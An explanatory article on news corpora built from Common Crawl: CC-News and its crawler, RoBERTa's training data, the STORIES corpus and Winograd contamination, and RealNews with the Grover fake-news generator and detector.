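# CC-News and the news corpora built from Common Crawl

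## What CC-News is and how the news crawl works

CC-News is an archive of pages from news websites around the world. The nonprofit Common Crawl has collected them since August 2016 using crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Common Crawl's archives, including CC-News, are free for anyone to download, and people who build language models commonly use them. A language model's training starts with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict words by training on a very large amount of unlabelled text. Researchers call a collection of text a corpus and measure its size in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads as single units.

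Readers easily confuse four collections. CC-News consists of raw web pages in hundreds of languages. RoBERTa's CC-News is the filtered English text that Facebook AI extracted from that archive to train its 2019 language model RoBERTa. RealNews is a corpus of English news articles, with details such as author and date, that Rowan Zellers and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl's general archive in 2019 to train Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news. STORIES, or CC-Stories, contains documents that Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le selected from Common Crawl in 2018 for sharing words with the questions in a commonsense test, and it is not a news corpus. When a paper lists "CC-News" as training data, the name may refer to the raw archive or to Facebook AI's extract.

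### Why news got its own crawl

Common Crawl's main archive has long contained news, but it comes out in large batches, roughly one a month. In a lecture, *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), an engineer who has worked on both the main crawl and the news crawl, explained that the main crawler drew up a list of about 4 billion addresses, divided it into 100 segments and worked through them over 14 days. A link found during a run has to wait for the next list, a delay that matters much more for a report on last night's vote than for an encyclopedia entry.

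The launch announcement, Common Crawl's *News Dataset Available* (2016), gave this mismatch as the reason for a separate crawl. A smaller dataset for news alone would let the organisation publish files shortly after the crawler wrote them. Common Crawl also wanted to try a different kind of crawler. The main crawl uses Apache Nutch, which works in batches, while the news crawl uses StormCrawler, an open-source toolkit for building crawlers that handle each link as it arrives. Common Crawl hoped this design would let it release data continuously, add new sites quickly and spend less on computing by keeping the same machines constantly busy.

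The idea came from Julien Nioche, the lead developer of StormCrawler, who supplied the first version of the news crawler for free and volunteered to help set it up. In *News Dataset Available*, a message to the project's mailing list on 5 October, Nagel (2016) gave the first figures of over 1,000 news sites, 50,000 articles a day and 1 gigabyte of compressed files a day. Nagel described the release as an early one. When Arora (2016), in *Common Crawl for News Articles*, asked the list how to retrieve articles from a source such as *The New York Times*, Nagel replied that the new dataset had none from that newspaper, probably because of a bug. Nagel added that many newspapers forbid crawling and that Common Crawl was aiming for a diverse sample.

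### From feed to archive file

A crawler starts from a set of addresses called seeds. For CC-News, these are mainly RSS and Atom feeds, which are machine-readable lists of links to a site's latest items, and news sitemaps, which are similar lists that sites maintain for search engines.

How Nagel found the first seeds had a lasting effect on which sites the crawl included. Nagel told KP (2016), in *News Crawler seed list*, that most came from DMOZ, a large public directory of websites. A script extracted 50,000 addresses from 40,000 sites that the directory classed as news. Nagel then fetched those pages and searched their code for a declared feed, which produced about 6,000 feeds from 3,000 sites. More than nine in ten of the candidate sites therefore dropped out, for reasons unrelated to their journalism. The search missed feeds that a page offered only through an ordinary link. Nagel acknowledged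 that a configuration mistake had also left redirected addresses unvisited. The script only partly handled the directory's non-English categories.

The operators load the seed addresses of feeds and sitemaps into a status index, a database that records whether the crawler has only discovered an address, has fetched it, or was redirected from it. The crawler reads each feed or sitemap, extracts the links to articles and adds them to the index. It then fetches the articles, subject to robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what they may take. The crawler writes the pages into WARC files, which Common Crawl adds daily to Amazon's public storage. Each file name contains a time stamp. For example, CC-NEWS-20160926211809-00000.warc.gz dates from the evening of 26 September 2016.

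WARC, the standard format for web archives, stores the traffic between a crawler and a web server. In an example from Nagel's lecture, a record begins with the time of capture, the page's URL and the server's IP address, followed by the server's response headers and the HTML exactly as the server sent it. Common Crawl keeps only successful responses and does not save images or style sheets, so its WARC records contain an article's text and structure but not its photographs.

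The news crawl's software went unchanged for years until early 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *News crawling with StormCrawler*, an automatic profile of the project, lists 148 code contributions, 128 from Nagel and 20 from Nioche, with none in the year before the count. In November 2025 Common Crawl's instructions still specified StormCrawler 1.18.1 and an old release of the Elasticsearch database. By April 2026 the project's front page, Common Crawl's *News Crawler*, specified version 3.5.1 and OpenSearch, a different database. The crawler still depends on feeds and sitemaps to discover articles, and support for sites that have neither is still an open item on the project's list. Common Crawl's *News Crawl*, the standing web page on the subject, still had its 2016 wording in March 2026, and the posts on Common Crawl's blog from mid-2025 to November 2026 announce no change to the news crawl.

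### Getting text out of raw pages

Common Crawl supplies HTML, so anyone who wants to train a model on the articles, or even count their words, first has to separate them from the rest of the page. Common Crawl publishes plain-text versions of its main archive, although these keep the menus and footers, but it publishes none for CC-News. Nagel said so in a 2017 message preserved in Greenstone's *WARC, WET, WAT FILES*. This was still true eight years later, when Zhang (2025), an undergraduate at UC Davis, asked in *Questions on News Common Crawl data* where to find the files of extracted article text that a published study had used. Nagel worked out that the files came from news-please, a program that extracts structured data from WARC files. Nagel had tried it some years before and found the quality good but the speed less so.

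An extraction program recovers an article's headline, author, publication date and body from a web page and removes the navigation bar, advertisements and other surrounding material. The largest published effort of this kind on CC-News is *Infini-News*, in which Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) of the University of Graz used the program trafilatura to process the entire archive, 180 terabytes of raw files. They chose trafilatura partly because it had an F1 score of 0.91 on a benchmark of 500 documents. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a program recovers the article while leaving out everything else. Keeping only the text and a few descriptive fields reduced the data to about a hundredth of its original size. Three quarters of the extracted articles include an author's name.

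Two teams can train on CC-News from the same week and still use noticeably different text, because the choice of program changes what ends up in the corpus. Lazzaroni and colleagues compared their Graz corpus with the output of fundus, a news scraper with hand-written extraction rules for 172 publishers. The comparison covered the same publishers and the same WARC files, from 48 hours in June 2022. A search for "Covid" returned 2,695 articles in the Graz corpus and 2,061 in the fundus output. Across nine search terms the typical gap was about 30%, which the researchers attributed mainly to stricter filters in fundus.

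Infini-News also makes the archive searchable. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, an informal account of the project, describes the raw material as some 30,000 files that a researcher would have to scavenge through to find a few hundred articles. Infini-News instead uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted by the characters that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the program can count them by finding the first and last with two binary searches. For a phrase of length *m* in a text of length *n*, the search time grows only as *m* log *n*. In tests on the full archive, the median search took about 6.5 milliseconds. An article that mentions a phrase twice adds two to the count.

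### How large the archive is

Lazzaroni and colleagues counted 1,357,027,742 CC-News articles with some extracted text between August 2016 and April 2026. That averages 11.6 million a month, or roughly 380,000 a day, more than seven times the rate at launch. The busiest month was November 2022, with 18.1 million. Common Crawl's main crawl of October 2026 alone gathered 2.16 billion pages, more than CC-News gathered in almost ten years.

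The archive contains about 1.19 trillion tokens. The researchers estimated this from a sample of a million articles using OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens; a different tokenizer would give a different total. The articles are short, with a median length of 607 tokens, and come from 103,052 registered domains.

English accounts for 507 million articles, about 37% of the total. Spanish follows with 135 million, then Russian with 88 million and German with 85 million. The main archive has a larger share of English, almost 47% of its pages in 2022 by Nagel's figures, though Common Crawl identified languages there with a different program. The counts are less reliable for small languages. Lazzaroni and colleagues ran several language classifiers, and for Eastern Mari, spoken in Russia, one found 6,612 articles and another 66,556. The same two classifiers differed by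 less than 3% on English.

The researchers inferred each site's country from clues such as the ending of its web address, the headquarters Wikidata lists for the outlet, and the publisher's address on the page. This gave them a country for 83.4% of articles. The United States has the largest share of the whole corpus at 22.2%, followed by Germany at 5.5% and Italy at 4.5%. In a test on 225 held-out sites, 88.8% of the countries the method assigned were correct. The American share is therefore a fair estimate, though wrong assignments and the sixth of the corpus with no country could change it.

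Infini-News contains 1.36 billion articles, compared with 1.12 billion for the same period in Factiva, Dow Jones's commercial news database. Infini-News has more articles in English (507 million against 388 million) and Spanish (135 million against 118 million), and the two are nearly level in Russian at about 88 million each. These counts are good evidence that the free archive is comparable to Factiva in volume, but weaker evidence about its coverage. Lazzaroni and colleagues did not remove duplicates, so their total includes reprints of agency stories, and we can't tell from article counts whether the two collections contain the same reporting.

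### How far the pages are news

CC-News includes a site if it has a feed or sitemap and the crawler has the address. No editor chooses what goes in, and even a careful local paper is left out if it has no feed or sitemap. Relying on feeds also lets in material that few people would call news. Some news sites sell slots in their feeds to advertisers, and the crawler follows those links like any others. Because it also detects sitemaps automatically, it may then collect thousands of pages from the advertiser's own site.

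The archive nonetheless includes 154 of the 172 established publishers that fundus supports, though they make up only a small part of it. In the June 2022 sample, a search for "inflation" found 37,189 articles in the full corpus and 1,810 from the fundus publishers. Two thirds of all the domains fall outside the million most popular sites on the web. Lazzaroni and colleagues argue that these obscure domains are real publishers because their method could assign a country to more than half of them. This is weak evidence, since the most common clue to a country was the ending of the web address, and a German advertiser's site ends in .de just as a German newspaper's does.

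Lazzaroni and colleagues list the absence of paywalled articles from premium outlets as a limitation, which holds wherever a server sends the text only to logged-in visitors. But many news sites send the whole article and use code in the reader's browser to check for a subscription, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which summarises Alex Reisner's November 2025 investigation for *The Atlantic*. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it saves the full text. Paywalled articles can also be collected before they are closed. Rich Skrenta, the organisation's director, said in the exchange with Zhang that publishers often leave an article open at first to attract search engines, then close it after 7 to 30 days. A crawler that follows news feeds has a good chance of saving the article while it is still open.

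Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) denies that the organisation goes behind paywalls, and states that its crawler does not log in or use any method to evade restrictions. This is compatible with Reisner's description of the mechanics, because a crawler can save a subscriber-only article without logging in. But Reisner examined Common Crawl's archives in general, so the amount of subscriber-only text in CC-News is still unknown. It is safer to assume that there is some.

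The archive also contains duplicates, because the crawler saves an agency report once for every site that runs it. The Graz team kept these copies on purpose so that researchers could trace how a story or a piece of propaganda spreads between outlets, but builders of language models usually want them removed.

A WARC record gives the time of the fetch, while the publication date has to come from the page itself. In most cases both fall in the same month, and the monthly totals by the two dates usually differ by less than a million articles. The fetch date is therefore good enough for studying a decade of coverage but too coarse for following a breaking story. The number of articles also varies over time. It dropped noticeably from about mid-2023, around the time many publishers began to block the crawler, and the crawler itself sometimes stops. Patel (2021), in *News Crawler Bug?*, noticed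 in June 2021 that new files had stopped appearing, and Nagel fixed the fault the same day. A longer break began on 23 October 2023. Kushin (2023) asked about it in *No new CC-NEWS files are listed since 2023-10-23 15:36:50*. Nioche answered that the team had paused the crawler for maintenance, and reported it running again on 27 October.

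## RoBERTa's news corpus and the STORIES corpus

RoBERTa began as a replication study. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that learns by guessing hidden words, and newer models soon outperformed it. Each was trained on different text, often private, so it was hard to tell whether the design or the data explained the improvement. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but retrained it more carefully. They used larger batches, hid different words each time a passage was repeated, and dropped a second training task, judging whether two passages belonged together. They also increased the training text from 16GB to more than 160GB. The larger version of RoBERTa has 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by 2026 standards. In July 2019 it had the highest average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English understanding.

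### The 160 gigabytes

BERT's original training text, a collection of books plus English Wikipedia, accounts for 16GB of the total. OpenWebText, a set of web pages shared in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, adds 38GB, and STORIES adds 31GB. RoBERTa's CC-News is the largest part at 76GB, about 47% of the total.

Facebook AI made CC-News by running the extraction program news-please on the English part of Common Crawl's news archive. Liu and colleagues report 63 million articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019, and a size of 76GB after filtering, but they do not describe the filter. That averages 1,200 bytes an article, or around 200 words, which is oddly short given that the median article in the University of Graz's count of the archive has 607 tokens. The 63 million may be the number before filtering.

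Facebook AI released RoBERTa and its code without the training text, so outsiders could not check it. When Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues needed a sample of RoBERTa's training data for *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), they had to assemble a substitute from similar sources, with RealNews in place of CC-News.

### More text and more training

To test the effect of the added text, Liu and colleagues trained one model on BERT's 16GB and another on all five corpora, for the same number of steps. They then trained for longer on all five.

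| Training text | Steps | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16GB | 100,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| 160GB | 100,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| 160GB | 300,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| 160GB | 500,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 whether it can tell if a film review is favourable. Training on ten times as much text raised the scores by 0.3 or 0.4 points. Training five times as long then raised SQuAD 2.0 by another 1.7 points, MNLI by 0.9 and SST-2 by 0.8. The new training procedure raised the SQuAD 2.0 score more than either the extra text or the longer training did. BERT had scored 81.8 on that test after training on almost the same books and encyclopedia articles.

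The table has no run of 500,000 steps on the small corpus, so some of the later gain may depend on the extra text. Liu and colleagues also concede in a footnote that their experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and variety, because the 160GB is both larger and more varied than the 16GB. Nor does the paper measure the effect of the news, which made up nearly half of RoBERTa's training text, because they added all three new corpora at the same time.

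### News on its own

Later in 2019, Google researchers tested news text separately while developing T5, a model that treats every language task as turning one text into another. They had built C4, 745GB of English text filtered from a single month of Common Crawl. For a "RealNews-like" version, they kept only pages from the websites in RealNews, which left 35GB. They trained the same model on each corpus for about 34 billion tokens.

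The model trained only on news scored 83.83 on GLUE, against 83.28 for the one trained on all of C4. It did slightly worse on SQuAD, with 80.39 against 80.88. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 72.38 against 71.36. Most of that gain seems to come from ReCoRD, a test in which the model fills in a missing name in a statement about a news story. The news model's answers were exactly correct 73.72% of the time, against 68.16% for the C4 model. Because SuperGLUE averages eight tasks, that difference adds about 0.7 points to the overall score.

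News training text mentions many of the same people and places as questions about news, and is written in a similar style, so it makes sense that the gain is concentrated on those questions. Other subjects followed the same pattern. On a reading test whose largest source is fiction, a model trained on Wikipedia and books scored nearly twice as high as the one trained on C4. But training on news did not help with summarising articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, where the news and C4 models scored 19.23 and 19.24. The training examples for that task are news articles, so they may have supplied what the C4 model lacked.

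The small advantage on GLUE is also not good evidence that news in particular helps. A 17GB corpus of pages shared on Reddit scored higher, at 84.03, and C4 without its quality filter scored lowest, at 81.46. Choosing decent websites may be enough to explain the advantage.

The T5 team's experiments on repetition also bear on RoBERTa's data test. When the team cut C4 down so that the model trained on the same text 64 times, the GLUE score fell by only 0.4 points, but with 1,024 repeats it fell by 3.7. By a rough count, RoBERTa went through the 16GB corpus about a hundred times in 100,000 steps and the 160GB corpus about ten times. At that length of training, repeating the small corpus had not yet done much harm, which may partly explain why the larger one added so little.

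### Later measurements

Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining the smaller version of RoBERTa on 11.9 million RealNews articles and, in separate runs, on biomedical papers, computer science papers and Amazon reviews. The model became better at predicting hidden words in the other three fields but slightly worse on news, where its loss, a measure of error, rose from 1.08 to 1.16. Its loss had started lower on news than on any of the others, so it probably had little left to learn there.

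The effect on tasks was similar. Accuracy in sorting news stories by topic stayed at 93.9, while the score on a task using computer science papers rose from 63.0 to 75.4. The score for spotting one-sided political articles rose from 86.6 to 88.2, but that test has only 65 articles and results varied by several points between runs. Continued training on computer science papers lowered the score for political articles from 86.6 to 76.4.

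In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing news publishers from training data. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl for educational value, after removing sites that barred AI crawlers. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well took out about 4% of the tokens, and the average score on ten general benchmarks went from 42.8 to 42.6. Scores on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time did not fall. The researchers explain this by noting that other sites republish the articles or report the same facts.

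This is a fair test of removing news from a corpus that has little of it, but the result doesn't apply to RoBERTa, whose corpus was nearly half news. The models trained on filtered data also lacked some specific knowledge. On questions written from *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9, compared with 27.5 for the one trained without the sites that barred crawlers and 27.3 for the one trained without any of the listed news publishers.

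Newspapers made much more difference in Norwegian. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion words of mostly Norwegian text that excluded copyrighted books and newspapers held by publishers. They then trained it for 10,000 more steps with newspapers, nonfiction books or fiction added separately. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The baseline did not get the extra steps, which inflates the gains somewhat, but extra training can't be the whole explanation because the fiction model got the same steps and scored below the baseline.

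When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, adding the copyrighted books and newspapers made very little difference. They suggest that either the total amount of training matters more than the source of the text, or Mistral's developers had already used similar text. Either explanation would also fit the English results.

A Swedish study found that training on news alone can make a model worse at newsroom tasks. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News. Its average score on six newsroom tasks, including writing headlines, naming the main people in a story and answering general-knowledge quizzes, fell from 39.73 to 36.98. The researchers attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites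 what a model learned earlier. When they made news 70% of the mixture and filled the rest with code, English and general Swedish text, the score rose to 41.48.

### Winograd schemas

STORIES came out of an attempt to test common sense. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun whose reference changes when one word is changed. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The two versions are grammatically identical, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers to tell what "it" means. The standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, has 273 such questions with two possible answers each, so guessing gets about half right.

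Earlier systems mostly relied on hand-built databases of facts. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used only a language model, which assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Their program replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asks the model which version is more likely. The obvious way is to compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences, but this penalises unusual words. The model may reject "trophy" merely because it seldom occurs. Trinh and Le got better results by scoring only the words after the pronoun. For the trophy, this is

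P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

and for the suitcase it is the same expression with "the suitcase" at the end. The higher probability wins. For one of their models this change raised accuracy on the 273 questions from 53.8% to 56.4%.

Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, argued that the approach could never work. Swapping "because" for "although" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, yet Saba claimed that a language model would give both versions nearly the same probability. This was an untested prediction about what models could learn from text, and RoBERTa's later scores on such questions count against it. Saba also noted that the thing a pronoun refers to is sometimes missing from the text. If someone wants to be a guitarist "because it is a great sounding instrument", "it" refers to a guitar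 that the sentence never mentions. This is a real limit on a method that works by substitution.

### How the test questions selected STORIES

Trinh and Le then built a corpus for the purpose. They ranked documents in Common Crawl by the word sequences they shared with the questions in commonsense tests, using the score

similarity = [1 × F1(1) + 2 × F1(2) + 3 × F1(3) + 4 × F1(4)] / 10

Here F1(*n*) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the sequences of *n* consecutive words in the document match those in the questions. Longer matches count for more because they are less likely to occur by chance. For a document with F1 values of 0.30 for single words, 0.10 for pairs, 0.02 for triples and 0 for sequences of four, the weighted sum is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.56, and dividing by 10 gives 0.056.

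That would have been a high score, since the best document in the collection reached only 0.083. Trinh and Le print an excerpt from that document, a passage of *Black Beauty* in which a boy whips a pony that will not jump a gate. They kept the top 0.1% of the ranking, nearly a million documents, and called the result STORIES because most of them told a long, connected story. The formula doesn't measure whether a document is a story, but it favors fiction because Winograd questions are miniature narratives full of people, pronouns and reasons, and fiction shares their vocabulary. The documents average more than 5,000 words each, based on the 31GB total that Liu and colleagues report.

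A single word-level model trained on STORIES answered 62.6% of the 273 questions correctly. An ensemble of ten models trained on four other corpora had reached 61.5%, and adding four STORIES models raised that to 63.7%. The best previous system had scored 52.8%. The single model's lead over the ten-model ensemble is only about three questions, so it means little. Its lead over a single model trained on other text, which scored 56.4%, is more substantial, at about 17 questions.

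STORIES was the best single corpus, but ten models spread over several corpora beat ten trained on STORIES alone. Variety also mattered in a much later experiment. *Meta-rater* (2025), a study of methods for selecting training text, found that restricting the text to Common Crawl lowered scores on all three groups of tasks it measured, commonsense reasoning most of all.

### The circularity objection

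Trinh and Le used the test questions to choose the training text, which makes the 62.6% hard to interpret because this could give the model an advantage even without the answers. They replied that questions without answers gave the model no supervision, and that earlier systems had also gathered material after seeing the questions. They also found questions from another test, a set of 122 pronoun problems, in a very highly ranked document, and removed them.

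The reply covers copied answers but not the possibility that a sentence much like the question gives the answer away. Someone who has read that a man couldn't lift a box "because it was so heavy" has, in effect, been told how to answer a question about a man who couldn't lift his son. The selection formula favours documents that contain such sentences. A cleaner design would have used half of the questions to select the documents and the other half to test the model.

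Part of the gain may also have innocent explanations. The bottom of the ranking was full of unintelligible text, so the formula also filtered for quality. The next best corpus after STORIES was a collection of books from Project Gutenberg, which nobody had matched to the questions, so narrative prose may be good training for working out whom "he" refers to. It remains unknown how much of the gain came from the matching.

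### RoBERTa and the Winograd questions

RoBERTa has the same problem, because Facebook AI included STORIES in its training text and then tested the model on WNLI, the part of GLUE derived from Winograd schemas. RoBERTa scored 91.3% on the development questions, and a combination of several RoBERTa models scored 89.0% on the test questions. Liu and colleagues describe STORIES as text "filtered to match the story-like style of Winograd schemas", but they do not discuss how this might affect the scores.

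Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) looked for the overlap directly in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*. They split each question into its two main verb phrases, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", and searched the training text for sentences with both phrases in that order, no more than ten words apart. Of the 273 original questions, 252 had at least one match in RoBERTa's training text. RoBERTa answered 91.7% of those correctly and 85.7% of the remaining 21.

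This is weak evidence that the overlap helped. With 21 questions, the difference comes to about one answer. The search also covered all of RoBERTa's corpora and the WNLI training questions used to fine-tune the model. Those questions are themselves derived from Winograd schemas, so many of the matches may not come from STORIES. BERT, which was not trained on STORIES, showed a larger gap, scoring 79.2% on 53 questions with a match and 69.5% on the other 220.

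Exact copies of a question seemed to give no advantage, which is relevant to the reply about answers. Emami and colleagues explain that a copy is as ambiguous as the original. Similar sentences with a clear meaning are more useful, and they remain after leaked questions are removed.

RoBERTa scored 91.2% overall in that study, which left little room to measure progress on the original challenge. Emami and colleagues cite earlier work by Trichelair and colleagues, who found that word association can answer 13.5% of the questions and that the success of Trinh and Le's ensemble came mainly from these easy questions. To replace the challenge, Emami and colleagues collected more than 64,000 pronoun problems from Reddit comments that were not in the usual training corpora. RoBERTa answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly, with almost the same accuracy whether or not a question had a match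 in its training text.

The format continues in WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 similar problems whose makers removed those that were easy for RoBERTa. Fan and colleagues used WinoGrande in 2025 to compare small models. The models scored between 52.2% and 57.5%, close to guessing, and the one trained on the most complete text scored lowest.

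## RealNews and the Grover fake-news model

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI studied how convincing machine-written propaganda could be and whether software could detect it. They needed a model that could write a complete news article to order, with a named outlet, a date and a byline. No large news corpus included that information, so they built one, RealNews.

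### Building the corpus

The team took the December 2016 to March 2019 releases of Common Crawl's general archive, which is separate from CC-News, and kept only pages from the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed. Each release has a label, such as CC-MAIN-2019-13 for March 2019. The team used roughly 15 rented machines with 72 processors each. A program called Newspaper extracted each article's text, headline, authors and date. After the team removed duplicates, 120GB remained. They set aside articles published in April 2019 for testing.

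RealNews takes articles from a list of approved domains, so it samples the news differently from CC-News, which relies on feeds and sitemaps and covers more than 100,000 domains. RealNews can include a newspaper that has no feed, and an advertiser's site can't get in through a link in another site's feed. But the list leaves out most small publishers, and Google in effect chose which sites counted as news. Nobody checked individual articles. Zellers and colleagues mention that some of the sites publish stories generated from templates, so the corpus isn't purely human-written even though it predates chatbots. Google's T5 team later reused the domain list for the news corpus in its own experiments.

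RealNews is free, but downloading it requires an application. The University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, still online in June 2026, limits the corpus to research and education and forbids using it for profit or passing it to third parties. Anyone can instead rebuild the corpus from Common Crawl with the team's public code.

### A model with five fields

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, and the user can steer it only by supplying the opening words. Grover instead treats an article as five fields and models their joint probability:

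p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

If the fields always came in this order, the model could write a body to fit a headline but not the reverse. Training it on every possible order would mean learning 5! = 120 orders. Zellers and colleagues instead split each training article's fields at random into two groups, sorted each group into the standard order, and had the model predict the first group and then the second. Each field is in one of two groups, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to learn. They also left out individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that the model could work with incomplete information.

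Grover generates a missing field from a prompt containing the fields the user has supplied, followed by a marker that opens the missing one. It stops when it produces that field's closing marker. For example, given a domain, date and headline, it can generate the body, then an author, and finally a replacement headline that suits the body better.

The largest version, Grover-Mega, has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, announced that February. Training took two weeks and about 20 passes over RealNews. Grover-Mega reached a perplexity of 8.7 on the April 2019 articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Supplying the metadata lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points across the three model sizes. The two smaller Grovers beat GPT-2 models of the same size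 by more than 5 points, which is unsurprising because GPT-2's training text was not limited to news.

### Readers' trust in rewritten propaganda

Zellers and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate mainstream news, propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, and Grover's versions of both. They used 100 articles of each kind, and three people rated each article. Average trust in the propaganda rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3 when Grover rewrote it, but human-written mainstream news scored higher than Grover's versions.

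The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. A peer reviewer for the NeurIPS 2019 conference suggested they were responding to style more than content, and an example in the paper fits this. A Natural News article against water fluoridation scored 1.7 for trust, while a Grover version in the style of *The Huffington Post* scored 2.7. The experiment is good evidence that Grover could make propaganda look respectable, but it didn't test whether anyone believed the claims.

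In *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020), Tan, Plummer and Saenko ran a similar trust test with *New York Times* articles and their photographs. Real articles scored highest, by a small margin. When shown the text alone and asked who had written it, participants recognised 68.8% of Grover's articles but only 49.2% of the real ones.

### Grover as a detector

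Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a detector by adding a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of an article to label the text human or machine. They trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 more, evenly split. They did the same with GPT-2, BERT and FastText, a simple program that counts word sequences. The table gives the percentage of articles each detector labelled correctly. Guessing would score 50.

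| Detector (parameters) | Text by Grover, 1.5 billion | Text by Grover, 355 million | Text by Grover, 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (1.5 billion) | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover (355 million) | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT (340 million) | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| FastText (11 million) | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

The paper's abstract summarises this as 92% for Grover against 73% for the best other detector, although the highest score for another detector in this test was 70.1%. The comparison favours Grover because the 92% comes from a detector more than four times as large as any non-Grover detector. Among detectors of about 350 million parameters, Grover led by 9 points on the same text. The largest Grover detector also started from a late checkpoint of the generator's training run, so the two were nearly the same model.

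The way language models choose words partly explains Grover's lead. If a model can pick any possible word, it sometimes picks an odd one, and the text drifts further from human writing as it goes on. Developers therefore limit the choice. Grover uses a method called nucleus sampling, which ranks the possible next tokens by probability and keeps only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of, say, 96%.

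People do use unlikely words. If the model's probabilities are accurate, each token in a human text has a 96% chance of falling within the permitted group, and a text of 500 tokens stays inside it throughout with probability

0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014

or about 1 in 700 million. The absence of rare words is thus strong evidence of a machine, provided the detector can tell which words the generator would have considered rare. Another copy of Grover is well placed to do that. BERT, which learned to guess hidden words instead of writing from left to right, is less well placed. It did worse even after extra training on RealNews, and Zellers and colleagues suggest the reason may be that it models text differently from the generator.

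### The argument for releasing Grover

Zellers and colleagues used these results to argue that they should publish the generator. They had spent about $10,000 on cloud computing to collect the data and $25,000 to train the largest model, so a determined propagandist could build the same thing. Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, so keeping it private would take that tool away from defenders and wouldn't stop attackers from getting a generator. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers added that the model still needed a lot of human direction to produce useful propaganda, and that a serious adversary would train something larger anyway.

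The argument's first step is sound for governments and well-funded groups, but weaker for people who could run a free model and had neither $35,000 nor the skill to train one. The same issue divided researchers over GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, citing the danger of misuse. MIT Technology Review quoted Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release was of little use because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a precedent. When OpenAI published the largest version in November 2019, it too gave detection as a reason. Grover's release was less open at first than the argument implies. The team published the smaller models but vetted applicants for Grover-Mega, approving more than 30 research groups before making it available to everyone in September 2019.

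The second step depends on having samples from the attacker's model. When the detector had only 16 to 256 Grover-Mega articles to learn from, its accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles by a smaller Grover model, for a total of 5,000, raised it to about 78%. Tan and colleagues object that defenders often don't know which model an attacker uses. But a detector trained on Grover's articles recognised 96% of those by GPT-2, a similar model, without having seen any of them.

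The test was also easier than real use because half the articles were machine-written. If only 100 articles in 10,000 were machine-written, and the detector misclassified 8% of each kind, it would correctly flag 92 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 792 human ones. Nearly nine in ten flagged articles would then be human-written. The project's web page, *Grover* (2019), acknowledged that accuracy might fall in practice and that both kinds of mistake could do serious harm.

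Detecting that a machine wrote an article also does not show that the article is false. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper blurred the two, since a machine can write an accurate summary and a person can write propaganda. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) argues that the stylistic differences between truth and falsehood may be subtler in machine-written text than in human writing. Zellers and colleagues concede that their detectors rely on patterns in the wording and do not check evidence.

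The strongest argument for releasing Grover is therefore that researchers with access could study the generator's weaknesses and improve on the detector. Neither use depends on the detector's 92% accuracy holding outside the laboratory. The argument that publishing a generator protects the public from it is much weaker.

### Detecting AI-written news since 2025

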